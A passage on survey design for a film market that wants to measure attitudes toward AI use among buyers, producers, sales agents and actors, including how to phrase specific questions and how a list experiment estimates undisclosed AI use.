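The market would need a few hundred answers from each group it wanted to compare, such as buyers, producers and sales agents. With samples of that size, a rise from 45% to 50% could easily be chance, while a rise from 45% to 60% almost certainly would not be. Few actors register for the market, so they would need a separate survey, perhaps through their unions.

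The questions would have to describe particular uses. "Do you approve of AI?" is too vague because people would define the term for themselves, as Harari did in his answer in Marrakech. It would be better to ask whether a producer should be able to use software to change an actor's line if the actor agrees, and then ask the same question about an actor who hasn't been told. Separate questions would cover what people do, what they approve of and what they would say in public.

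People who hide their use of AI might also hide it from a survey, even an anonymous one. Researchers have a method for this called a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I flew to Cannes this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have used AI on a film without telling the audience." If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second averages 2.4, about 30% of respondents have probably done this, although no individual has had to say so. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the sample would have to be even larger.
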